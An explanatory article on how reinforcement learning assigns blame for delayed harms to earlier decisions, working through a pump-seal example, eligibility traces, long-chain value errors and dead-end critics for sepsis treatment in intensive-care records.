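# Assigning blame for delayed harms to the earlier decisions that caused them

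## What it means to blame an earlier decision

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action in a sequence contributed to a later outcome. Credit can be positive or negative, and credit for a harm is blame. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward and less penalty. If a penalty arrives right after the action that caused it, learning is fairly easy. If it arrives a hundred actions later, any of those hundred actions could have caused it.

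Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, posed the problem in 1961. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss after a vast number of decisions, and the result alone does not show which ones mattered. Dividing the result equally among a million decisions, so that each gets a millionth, works only if they contribute more or less independently, which in chess they do not. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collects half a dozen later restatements of Minsky's question and uses them to define credit assignment as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome.

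The problem has become more pressing as language models have begun to work as agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts their runs at 10 to more than 100 turns, and the only feedback comes at the end, when the run succeeds or fails. If a wrong step at turn 3 makes a run fail, the dozens of correct steps after it can receive the same penalty.

### A pump with a cheap or a sound seal

Suppose a program maintains a water pump. At step 1 it fits either a cheap seal or a sound one. From step 2 to step 99 it makes choices, such as which valve to open or which reading to log, that have no effect on the pump or on anything else that matters. Each of those steps brings a small random reward with mean 0. At step 100 the program has no choice to make. The pump bursts with probability 0.5 if it has the cheap seal and 0.1 if it has the sound one, and a burst subtracts 100 from the reward.

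The *state* is the situation at a step, which here consists of the step number and the seal inside the pump. An *action* is what the program does at that step. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and this program's policy gives the two seals equal probability. An *episode* is one complete run, from first state to last.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes an earlier test with a similar design, called "umbrella", in a set of small diagnostic tasks. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) explains that the first action in this test determines the final reward, up to 100 steps later, while random rewards that no action can influence arrive in between. The pump adds chance at the end, so neither seal guarantees the outcome.

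The *return* from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, with costs as negative numbers. Many systems also apply a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Even a discount factor close to 1 can greatly reduce the weight of a late harm. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 for the burst counts as only about 37 (100 × 0.99⁹⁹) when the program chooses the seal 99 steps earlier. With γ = 0.9, it counts as about 0.003. Whoever sets the discount factor therefore decides, before learning starts, how much a late harm can matter. The pump example uses γ = 1, which keeps the penalty at 100.

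The *value* of a state, V, is the expected return from that state if the program follows its policy. The *action value*, Q, is the expected return after a particular action in that state. The small rewards average out to nothing, so only the burst enters the calculation:

Q(cheap) = 0.5 × (−100) = −50

Q(sound) = 0.1 × (−100) = −10

V(start) = 0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × (−10) = −30

The *advantage* of an action is Q minus V, which is how much better or worse the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. The cheap seal has an advantage of −50 − (−30) = −20, and the sound seal has +20. At every later step the seal is already in place, and all available actions have the same expected return, which is −50 with a cheap seal and −10 with a sound one. Q and V are therefore equal, and the advantage is 0.

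| Choice | Q | V | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap seal, step 1 | −50 | −30 | −20 |
| Sound seal, step 1 | −10 | −30 | +20 |
| Any choice at steps 2 to 99, cheap seal in place | −50 | −50 | 0 |
| Any choice at steps 2 to 99, sound seal in place | −10 | −10 | 0 |

These true values are the standard for judging every method. A perfect method would put all the blame on the choice of the cheap seal and none on the other 98 choices. Misattribution includes both blame placed on any of those 98 and blame that the choice of seal should have received but didn't.

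The program does not start out with the table; it has to estimate the entries from experience, and there are two basic ways to do so. A *Monte Carlo estimate* is an average of the returns from complete runs. After 100 runs with a cheap seal the average return will lie near −50, typically within 5 or so. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* does not wait for the end of the run. After each step it moves the estimate for the state just left, s, towards the reward r that has just come in plus the estimate for the next state, s′:

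V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is a step size, usually small. If the estimate for the current state is −20, the reward is 0, the estimate for the next state is −50, α is 0.1 and γ is 1, the new estimate is −23. The program has learned something without seeing a burst, but it learned it from another estimate, and any error in that estimate spreads. A learned estimate of V or Q that a system uses to judge actions before the outcome arrives is called a *critic*.

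### Average effect, prediction and counterfactual

The definition from Pignatelli and colleagues relies on "influence", which can mean several things. They treat an assignment of credit as a function of a context, an action, and an outcome or goal, and compare ten versions from the literature but do not choose a best one. Most of the disagreement is over whether to measure how bad an action is on average, how strongly it predicts the harm, or whether this particular harm would have happened without it.

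The advantage answers the question about averages, and for improving a policy that is usually the right one to ask. Standard training methods (policy gradients) raise or lower the probability of each action in proportion to its estimated advantage. But the average is relative to the policy. Suppose the program already fits the sound seal nine times out of ten. V is then −14, and the cheap seal has an advantage of −36. If it fits the cheap seal nine times out of ten, V is −46 and the advantage of the cheap seal is only −4. The seal and the burst rate are the same in both cases. A bad choice that a policy makes nearly every time attracts hardly any blame by this measure, because the comparison is with the policy's own habits. (The sound seal, on its rare appearances, then earns +36, so the training signal still points the right way.)

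A decision can predict a harm without causing it, so blaming decisions for the harms they predict can be badly misleading. Suppose that in the example the program sometimes orders an inspection at step 50, which has no effect on whether the pump bursts. It orders one in 80% of the runs with a cheap seal and in 20% of the runs with a sound one. Pumps that get an inspection now burst 42% of the time, against 18% for the rest, so the inspection is a good predictor of bursts. A critic that has the seal type as an input will still give the inspection an advantage of 0. A critic that works from a log without the seal type will estimate action values of −42 with an inspection and −18 without one. It will then give the inspection an advantage of −12, more than half the size of the cheap seal's correct advantage.

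Zhang warns against merging predictive value and causal contribution into one unspecified number called credit, and proves that two worlds can produce exactly the same records of text, actions and rewards even though the average effect of the action is +1/2 in one and −1/2 in the other. When the log omits something relevant, it may therefore be impossible to tell even whether the action helped or hurt on average, and adding more entries of the same kind will not help.

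For the original pump, the advantage is a causal measure. A coin toss picks the seal, so nothing else can differ systematically between the two groups of runs, and the gap of 40 in average return is the average causal effect. Pignatelli and colleagues do not class the advantage as causal, arguing that action values capture statistical association. That objection applies when a program learns from someone else's records, because whoever made the choices may have had reasons that the records leave out.

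Courts ask whether an exposure caused a particular harm. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) uses the example of Anders, a man who develops myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a vaccination. Under the usual legal criterion, "but for", the exposure caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened to Anders without the vaccine, so we can only estimate the probability that it caused his myocarditis. Asking whether an intervention produced an outcome that has already happened is a different problem from asking what the intervention tends to do, even though the same data often have to serve for both. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) traces this distinction back to John Stuart Mill in 1843.

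The same burst rates can be consistent with different probabilities that a cheap seal caused a particular burst. Suppose there are 100 pumps, each of which would behave in a fixed way with each seal. In one version, 10 burst with either seal, 40 burst only with a cheap seal, and 50 never burst. In another, 50 burst only with a cheap seal, 10 burst only with a sound one, and 40 never burst. Both versions give 50 bursts in 100 with cheap seals and 10 in 100 with sound seals. Since each pump gets one seal per run, we cannot distinguish the versions from data on seals and bursts, however much we collect. But if a pump burst with a cheap seal, the probability that a sound seal would have prevented the burst is 40/50, or 0.8, in the first version and 1 in the second.

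Statisticians call this quantity the probability of necessity. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives its general lower bound as 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the risk ratio, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. For the seals RR is 5, so the probability lies between 0.8 and 1. Getting a single figure requires an assumption. If no pump would burst with a sound seal but survive with a cheap one, and the choice of seal is random, a theorem in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) yields exactly 0.8. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, assume instead that random outcomes are drawn again wherever the replayed run departs from the real one, which gives 0.9 for the pump. Neither assumption can be tested with the returns. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) concludes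 that in drug litigation, too, perfect knowledge of average effects still leaves a range of possible probabilities. Measuring other relevant variables can narrow that range.

The average and the counterfactual can therefore give different results for the same run. Half of all runs with a cheap seal end without a burst, so those runs have no harm to explain. Choosing the cheap seal still has an advantage of −20, and a program meant to prevent future bursts should penalize that choice. One burst in six follows a sound seal, yet choosing the sound seal has an advantage of +20. Li and colleagues object that the advantage cannot describe what would have happened in a specific run, and they propose formal criteria for credit that can. They are right, but how much this matters depends on whether the aim is to train a policy or to explain an accident.

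### Why late harm is hard to trace

Delay by itself changes nothing in the table above. With γ = 1, the cheap seal has an advantage of −20 whether the burst comes at step 10 or step 1,000. Delay is a problem because most methods, as Pignatelli and colleagues point out, use closeness in time as a stand-in for cause, for instance through fading traces of recent actions. For the pump, this puts the most blame on the last choices before the burst, which are all irrelevant, and the least on the furthest one, which caused it.

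Chance makes any single run poor evidence. If we compare one run with a cheap seal to one with a sound seal, ignoring the small rewards, the cheap seal does worse with probability 0.45, the sound seal does worse with probability 0.05, and the two runs end alike with probability 0.5.

With so many unrelated choices in between, some will seem to affect the return by chance. Suppose that each of the 98 later choices has two options and that the program has completed 20 runs, with each option taken in ten of them. For any one of these choices, the probability of an accidental gap in average return of 40 or more, as large as the true gap between the seals, is about 0.08. Roughly eight of the 98 choices would therefore falsely look as important as the seal. More runs remove this problem, because after 200 an accidental gap of 40 would be six standard deviations out, and only the seal would still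 show a gap that large.

That remedy no longer works when bursts are rare. Suppose a cheap seal bursts only once in 1,000 runs on average and a burst costs 50,000, so that Q is still −50. The probability of no bursts in 1,000 runs with a cheap seal is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A method that learns only from outcomes then has no blame to assign, and a Monte Carlo estimate would put the cost of the cheap seal at about zero. With one burst in the 1,000 runs (also a probability of about 0.37), the estimate happens to be right, and with two (0.18) it is −100, twice the true value. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one burst, the program needs about 3,000 runs with a cheap seal, or 6,000 in all if it keeps picking each seal equally often.

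Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish credit assignment from exploration. Exploration finds an informative run, and credit assignment begins once that run is in the data. This division is sensible for rewards but awkward for harms, because the informative run is the one in which the pump bursts.

A harm that occurs after the episode ends is never counted. If the pump's episodes stopped at step 80, both seals would have an action value of 0, and even a million runs would not show a difference between them. No method of dividing the return among decisions can help, because the return doesn't include the harm. To count the harm, someone has to lengthen the episode or add an estimate of the harm to the reward.

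## Eligibility traces on a chain of a hundred steps

If the burst does fall inside the episode, some procedure has to carry the blame from step 100 back to step 1. The classic method is temporal-difference learning with eligibility traces, which Richard Sutton set out in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, attribute the older idea of a trace to Klopf's 1972 hypothesis that a neuron stays open to learning briefly after it fires.

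Everything in the method depends on one quantity, the *TD error*, which is the bracket in the update rule for TD learning:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It is the amount by which one step turned out better or worse than the estimate for the state had predicted. TD(0), the simplest version, corrects only the estimate for the state just left. Suppose that all estimates start at 0, α is 0.1 and the pump bursts in the first run with a cheap seal. The TD error at step 100 is −100, the estimate for that state falls to −10, and the choice of seal gets no blame at all. (The small random rewards also cause small errors along the way, which we can ignore.)

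TD(λ) spreads each error over earlier states too. It keeps a number e(s) for every state, the eligibility trace, which starts each run at 0. At every step the program does the following:

1. It multiplies all traces by γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1.
2. It adds 1 to the trace of the current state.
3. It adds αδe(s) to the estimate for every state s.

A state visited k steps ago therefore receives the current error with weight (γλ)ᵏ, unless the program has visited it again since. To estimate the value of actions, the program keeps a trace for each state-action pair and applies the same updates to Q. With λ = 0, the traces vanish after one step, so the method reduces to TD(0).

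The fading weights look arbitrary, but they also follow from a different starting point. An *n-step return* adds up the actual rewards for n steps and then uses the estimate for the state reached:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With n = 1 this is the target of TD(0), and with n large enough to reach the end of the run it is the full return. Instead of picking one n, we can mix them all:

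(1 − λ)[G⁽¹⁾ + λG⁽²⁾ + λ²G⁽³⁾ + …]

Moving an estimate towards this mixture (the "forward" view) has exactly the same effect as updating it through the trace (the "backward" view), as long as the estimates stay fixed while the errors come in. The difference between an n-step return and the current estimate equals the discounted sum of the next n TD errors, because the estimates in between cancel. The error k steps ahead therefore appears in every return longer than k steps. The weights of those returns add up to λᵏ and the discount is γᵏ, which together give the trace's factor of (γλ)ᵏ.

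### The blame after one burst

With the ordinary settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the choice of seal, 99 steps before the pump bursts, has a weight of (γλ)⁹⁹ = 0.9405⁹⁹, or 0.0023. The last irrelevant choice, at step 99, has a weight of 0.94, about 400 times as much. The seal's weight is so small because, in the forward view, only returns of 100 steps or more contain the burst, and they make up just 0.95⁹⁹, or 0.6%, of the mixture. Discounting then reduces that to 0.23%.

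| Setting | Weight on the seal | Weight on the last irrelevant choice | Seal's share of the weight on all 99 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.94 | 0.015% |
| γ = 0.99, λ = 1 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.6% |
| γ = 1, λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |

Even when γ and λ are both 1, so that the trace doesn't decay, 99% of the blame for a single burst falls on choices that had nothing to do with it. The method is then a Monte Carlo estimate, and only averaging over many runs removes the blame from those choices. For this to work, the step size α has to shrink. If it stays at 0.1, the estimates never settle, and with a cheap seal in place, the gap between the estimated values of two equally harmless options keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 16.

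Lower values of λ reduce this noise, and they rely on the estimates to do the rest. Once the estimates are right, the program no longer needs the burst to find the culprit. With γ = 1, the value of the start is −30 and the value after fitting a cheap seal is −50, so the TD error at step 1 is −20, which is exactly the advantage of the cheap seal. It arrives when the trace of that choice is still fresh. The burst, 99 steps later, produces an error of −50, and a run that ends without one produces +50. Those errors still land mostly on the latest choices, but they cancel on average. TD learning thus turns a late harm into immediate bad news, provided that it has already learned how bad the news is. (Generalized advantage estimation, a common way to compute advantages when training a policy, weights TD errors in the same way.)

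Both γ and λ reduce the weight of a late harm, but only γ changes the true values. With a table of values and a suitably shrinking step size, TD(λ) converges to the true values whatever λ is. Suppose the cheap seal saves 10 at step 1 and the sound seal prevents an expected loss of 40. With γ = 1, the sound seal is the better choice. With γ = 0.98, the 40 shrinks to 5.4, so the cheap seal becomes optimal and a program that learns perfectly will fit it every time. Li and colleagues object that discounting treats a distant reward as less likely to be the result of the action. That objection seems fair wherever designers choose γ to make learning easier rather than because late harm matters less.

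### A hundred runs, a thousand, or 10⁴³

How long does it take for the blame to travel back? Published answers differ enormously, because they count different things.

Without traces, blame moves back one step per run. If the first run with a cheap seal ends in a burst, it changes the estimate for step 100. The next such run changes the estimate for step 99. The choice of seal first gets blame on the hundredth such run, which comes after about 200 runs in all if the program picks both seals equally often. More generally, Li and colleagues showed that when the only reward comes at the end of T steps, tabular TD(0) needs on the order of T episodes and T² updates before credit reaches the first state.

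*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposes splitting the final return over the steps that led to it. Its conclusion about TD is far more pessimistic: the number of updates TD needs to correct its bias is exponential in the delay. The theorem is about the size of the first update. If estimates start at 0, an action i steps before the last one gets no update before episode i, and its first update is the final reward times αⁱ⁺¹. For the seal, with α = 0.1, that is −100 × 0.1¹⁰⁰, or −10⁻⁹⁸. So the blame reaches the seal on the hundredth run, as Li and colleagues say, but is far too small to affect anything.

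Neither result gives the number of runs the program needs to learn that the cheap seal is bad, since later runs keep adding to that first tiny amount. For the pump, we can calculate this number. Every run with a cheap seal passes through the same states, and each update moves a state's estimate a tenth of the way towards the next state's estimate. The expected estimate for the seal after m such runs is its true value times the probability of at least 100 successes in m independent trials, each with a 0.1 chance of success. It reaches half the true value after about 1,000 runs. A delay twice as long would need about twice as many runs, so learning is slow, but the number of runs does not grow exponentially with the delay.

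The exponential figure holds under different assumptions. If the step size is 1/i at the i-th update, each estimate is a plain average of all its targets so far, including the worthless early ones, and each link in the chain has to average out the bad early targets it got from the link after it. The seal's estimate would then need roughly 10⁴³ runs to get halfway. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also consider agents that take a different random route each time, so blame can move back only when a route returns to the right states. They acknowledge that with a fixed step size and one repeated path, the growth is only "superquadratic". The pump is that easier case, so their warning about exponential growth doesn't apply to every delayed reward.

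Traces help much more than you would expect from a weight of 0.0023. With λ = 0.95, the same calculation gives about 55 runs instead of 1,000. Each update carries blame back 20 steps on average, so blame can cross the chain in about six stages rather than all at once. With λ = 1, the calculation gives 7 runs, but the estimates are as noisy as the returns.

Watkins's Q(λ), a popular variant, loses much of this gain because it resets all traces to zero whenever the agent takes an action other than the one it currently rates best. It does this because what happens after such an action is no longer evidence about the best policy. If the agent takes such actions 5% of the time, the trace of the seal survives the 98 irrelevant choices in only 0.7% of runs.

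### Errors that add up along the chain

These counts assume a table with a separate entry for every state. Larger problems need a neural network, whose estimates are always slightly off, and each update passes its error on to the next, as *GTRL* (2026) points out. A lemma in *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) shows that if each update adds an error of at most ε, a chain of D updates adds at most Dε. For the pump, an error of 0.4 per link is less than 1% of the true value of −50, but over 99 links it could accumulate to about 40, the entire difference between the seals.

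That is the worst case, in which all errors are in the same direction. Independent errors would mostly cancel and leave about 4. But the errors often are in the same direction. Many methods update towards the value of the action that looks best, and an action can look best because its estimate is too high. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, describe how such overestimates spread through repeated updates.

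In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in a task that resembles a combination lock. The lock has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. They trained one network with ordinary one-step updates and another with 64-step returns, without discounting, on records that covered the whole lock. The one-step network's performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Its estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap grew with distance from the end. Both networks had similar TD errors, so monitoring those errors would not have revealed the problem. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

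The same team gave standard methods up to a billion recorded steps, 1,000 times the usual amount, on four hard simulated robot tasks, and no method solved all four. Replacing one-step updates with n-step returns in one of the methods improved results on many of the tasks, with the same network size and otherwise the same training objective. This is good evidence that the length of the chain is a large part of the problem, but it doesn't prove that one-step TD must fail. Park and colleagues allow that a much bigger network with a very low learning rate might succeed.

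According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), the accumulated error with discounting scales with 1/(1 − γ) for one-step updates and with 1/(1 − γʰ) for updates over chunks of h steps. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 for single steps and about 10 for chunks of ten.

Longer returns also have a drawback when a program learns from old records. An n-step return includes the consequences of whatever the recorded agent did next. If somebody fits a sound seal and then runs the pump dry, a long return attributes the damage to the seal. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, show how serious this can be in a task where a simulated humanoid has to cross a maze over thousands of steps. One-step TD never solved it. The success rate was 38.4% with four-step returns, but only 6.1% with 64-step returns. Rewards in this task are never positive, so no true value can exceed 0, yet in 14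 of 15 runs of one-step TD the average estimate rose above 0 and later exceeded 900.

Their own method keeps the one-step updates and adds penalties for estimates that contradict each other over longer stretches. Acting optimally from now on cannot be worse, on average, than following the recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally. When the estimates violate this rule, the penalty pushes them toward satisfying it. With stretches of 64 steps, the success rate was 75.7%.

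The words "on average" matter for harms that depend on chance. Half of all runs with a cheap seal end without a burst. If the stretches were long enough to span a whole run of the pump, each of those runs would seem to prove that the cheap seal can't be as bad as −50. The penalty would raise the seal's estimate after each one and do nothing after a burst, so only the ordinary TD update would lower it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this bias. In tests with random noise added to the actions, their method still matched or beat one-step TD, but a rare and severe failure is a harsher test than noisy movement.

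A more radical remedy shortens the chain by joining long segments. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) estimates the distance between two states by adding the distances to and from a state in between. In the best case, the number of chained updates grows only with the logarithm of the delay, so a path of 100 steps needs about 7. Jeon and Lee point out that learning the segments in random order can still produce a long chain. They repeatedly halve each recorded path and train on the short pieces first, which raised the best average score on five very long tasks from 55 to 64. Both methods rely on having a state to reach and a deterministic environment. The expected cost of a burst isn't a distance, and nobody has yet shown that joining segments works for estimating it.

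### Traces that peak late

If the trouble with the seal is that its trace fades too soon, a trace that rises first and fades later might do better. Klopf had originally described credit of that shape. Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces*, build it from a chain of n leaky stores, modelled on cascades of chemical reactions in cells. Each action feeds the first store, each store leaks into the next, and the last one serves as the trace. An action t steps back has a weight proportional to

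tⁿ⁻¹e^(−(n−1)t/T)

which is greatest at t = T, a delay that the designer chooses. More stores make the peak narrower. (The n here is the number of stores and has nothing to do with n-step returns.)

For the pump we could set T to 99 and use ten stores. The seal then gets the largest weight, and the choice at step 99 gets almost none. But the peak is wide, so the choice at step 34 still has half the seal's weight. The seal's share of the total is about 3%, which is 200 times its share under the ordinary trace, but the other 97% of the blame still goes to the wrong choices. Setting T also requires knowing in advance that cheap seals fail after 99 steps. If the delay varied from burst to burst, the peak would often fall on the wrong choices.

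The experiments test a somewhat different problem, in which a network computes its error correctly but receives it late, while new inputs keep arriving. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ordinary traces worked up to a delay of 10 images and broke down at 20. Cascades with more stores kept accuracy high up to a delay of 50. On the harder photographs of CIFAR-10, ordinary traces lost accuracy at every delay tested. In two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, even programs with few stores could learn despite long delays. In a small version of the video game Space Invaders, the best cascade scored at most half as much as a perfect memory, even at the shortest delay. In all three control tasks, only the part of the program that chooses actions received late errors, while its critic received errors without delay. These results support the cascade as a memory for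 a known lag, but they are little evidence that it can find the cause of a harm when nobody knows the lag.

### The case for recency

Moving the peak can also make TD learning diverge, even without a neural network or old data. Daley and colleagues construct an example with two states and no rewards, so the true value of both states is 0. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.4 and switches with probability 0.6. The algorithm applies each TD error one step late, to the state before the one in which it arose. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, the high one should fall. But the state that follows it is usually the low one, whose error is positive, so the high estimate rises instead. Unless the two estimates start out exactly equal, they drift apart without limit.

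They also prove that this cannot happen as long as the weights on later errors never increase with delay. Such weights are equivalent to a mixture of n-step returns with no negative shares, and learning from any such mixture converges to the true values. This explains why cascading traces can work where the example fails. They compensate for an error that arrives late, whereas the example delays errors that were on time.

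The shape of the decline seems to matter less than its length. Daley and colleagues compared several traces, adjusted to learn at the same expected rate, on a row of 19 states where an agent moved left or right at random. Traces that fell in stages did as well as the usual smooth ones, and better when the step size was large. With large step sizes, traces that were cut off after 10 or 20 steps did worse than those with a long tail.

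Recency is also often a good guess. Most of what happens to a pump, or to anything else, depends more on what someone just did to it than on any one of the hundred choices before that. The guess requires only one extra number per state and one multiplication per step, with no model of how pumps fail. The convergence proofs guarantee that the estimates become correct after enough runs, including runs in which the pump bursts, even if the blame after each burst goes almost entirely to the wrong choices.

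## Sepsis deaths in intensive care: critics that estimate the risk of each treatment

A program that learns which treatments to avoid has to learn from deaths already in hospital records, because experimenting on patients could kill them. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses such records to study sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and the wrong dose of either can harm a patient.

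Earlier programs tried to learn the best dose from records, which requires knowing how every alternative would have turned out, including those that doctors never tried. Fatemi and colleagues aimed only to learn which treatments to avoid. For that, it may be enough to know that a treatment usually ended badly for a certain kind of patient.

### One critic for death and one for recovery

A *dead-end* is a state from which death follows with probability 1, whatever anyone does next. A patient can enter one long before dying. In MIT News' *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, Killian compares it to a dead-end street, where all of the road after the turning is part of the dead end. A *rescue* state is one from which recovery is certain if the right treatment follows at every step, though the patient can still die if somebody makes a mistake.

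The first critic, Q_D, learns from a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. The second, Q_R, learns from +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Both use one-step TD updates that assume the best available treatment at every later step. With perfect learning, −Q_D would be the lowest probability of death still achievable after the treatment, and Q_R the highest probability of recovery. The method raises a flag only if both critics agree, because real estimates contain errors. Without errors, one critic would be enough, since every stay ends in death or recovery and the two probabilities would add up to 1.

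Neither critic discounts future rewards (γ = 1), so every dead-end has a value of exactly −1, however long the patient survives in it, and no other state has that value. With γ = 0.95, a patient certain to die in 18 steps (three days in this study) would have a value of about −0.4, the same as a patient with a 40% risk of dying at the next step and none afterwards.

### A cap on dangerous treatments

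Let P be the probability that a treatment leads straight to a dead-end, and F the probability that the patient dies at the very next step. Fatemi and colleagues want every policy π to meet a *security condition*:

if P + F ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ

A policy may thus choose a treatment with an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or to death at most 20% of the time. Nobody can read P off the records, because dead-ends carry no label there. The authors prove that a policy meets the condition for every λ if it obeys a rule that needs only the first critic:

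π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

The proof looks at where the patient can be one step later. A dead-end has a value of −1, and death brings a reward of −1. Recovery contributes 0. Any other state contributes minus the probability that the patient dies later despite the best possible care. If M is the total probability of reaching such a state and then dying, then

−Q_D = P + F + M

M cannot be negative, so −Q_D is at least P + F. If P + F is at least λ, then 1 + Q_D is at most 1 − λ, and the cap is strict enough.

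In the pump example, a burst stands in for death. The risk values are −0.5 for the cheap seal and −0.1 for the sound one, so the program may fit the cheap seal with probability at most 0.5 and the sound one with probability at most 0.9. Neither seal leads straight to a burst or a dead-end, since even the cheap one holds half the time. P and F are therefore 0, the whole risk is M, and the security condition alone would allow any policy. The cap is stricter, but the program's existing coin toss already satisfies it, while the best policy, which always fits the sound seal, breaks it. With only two options, capping the sound seal at 0.9 forces the program to fit the cheap one at least 10% of the time, which raises the burst rate from 10% to at least 14%. The rule only limits exposure to dangerous choices, so the program needs another way to choose the best remaining option.

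The cap also holds when the critic has some errors, as long as dead-ends have a value of −1, no estimate is above 0, and no estimate is higher than the target computed from the estimates one step later. Since a dead-end leads only to other dead-ends or to death, its value can be right even while the rest of the critic is poor. But overestimation breaks the third condition, as Fatemi and colleagues admit, and the kind of network they use is well known to overestimate.

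### Flags in the hours before death

The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The study includes 19,611 adults with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. It divides up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and classifies the treatment at each step as one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels.

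A third network summarizes the patient's state in 64 numbers. At each step it updates this summary using the previous treatment and 44 items such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. It is trained to predict the next set of measurements from the summary and the current treatment. The two critics work from the summary alone. Because deaths are rare, every training batch of 64 steps includes two extra steps from the ends of fatal stays. This makes such steps several times as common in training as in the records, so the critics' outputs are better treated as risk scores than as literal probabilities.

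A treatment gets a red flag if Q_D is at or below −0.25 and Q_R is at or below 0.75. The limits for a yellow flag are −0.15 and 0.85. A patient's state gets a flag if the critics' median values over all 25 treatments cross the same limits. Even a red flag indicates a risk well short of the certain death that defines a dead-end, and the authors warn against reading it as one. They tested the flags on 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors whose records were not used in training.

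| Hours before the end of the record | Red-flagged treatments, non-survivors | Red-flagged treatments, survivors | Red-flagged states, non-survivors | Red-flagged states, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

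The flags predict death and seldom appear on survivors, but they miss most deaths. Four hours before death, 78% of non-survivors had no red flag. The 2.7% flagged 48 hours before death, whom the paper describes as already on unavoidable dead-end trajectories, number at most seven. Lasting flags predict death better than single ones. About a third of non-survivors stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours at some point, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

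Fatemi and colleagues interpret the 12.2% at 24 hours as treatments that reduced the patients' chances of survival. A red flag can't show that, because it measures how much risk remains after a treatment, and most of that risk may have been there before. For example, once the pump has a cheap seal, each of the 98 harmless choices that follow has a Q_D of −0.5 and a Q_R of 0.5, so all of them get a red flag. The table is consistent with existing risk explaining most of the flags, since the shares of flagged treatments and flagged states are close at every hour.

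Blaming a decision requires comparing it with the alternatives. At step 1 the cheap seal is 0.4 worse than the best option, and at every later step all options are equal. Unlike the advantage, this gap doesn't depend on how often the program fits cheap seals. The study makes a similar comparison for 74 non-survivors and 77 survivors with at least 24 hours of records before their first flag, red or yellow, and 16 hours after it. In both groups the critics' values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag, as doses of fluid and vasopressor rose sharply. After the flag, values improved slightly in both groups, then kept improving for survivors and collapsed for non-survivors. In both groups, the treatments that doctors gave had clearly worse values than the fifth-best of the 25 options. The study concludes that better treatments were available and that the choice of treatment may have helped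 push patients into dead-ends.

The study's death count includes patients who asked to stop treatment or whose doctors disconnected life support. If families and doctors usually choose to stop treating patients in a certain state, those patients die, and the critic will learn that the state is a dead-end even if a treatment could have worked. In one case that the paper presents in detail, a nurse had already noted a possible move to comfort care at about the time the values fell.

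### Averaging over the worst outcomes

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) has the critics estimate the whole distribution of returns, because an average can hide rare but very bad outcomes. The method then averages only the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 10%, which gives a measure called the conditional value at risk. Training also includes a penalty that lowers the values of treatments that are rare in the records. On 6,188 patients from a newer version of the database, with one-hour steps, the new method gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the method separates survivors from non-survivors (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.66 to 0.79.

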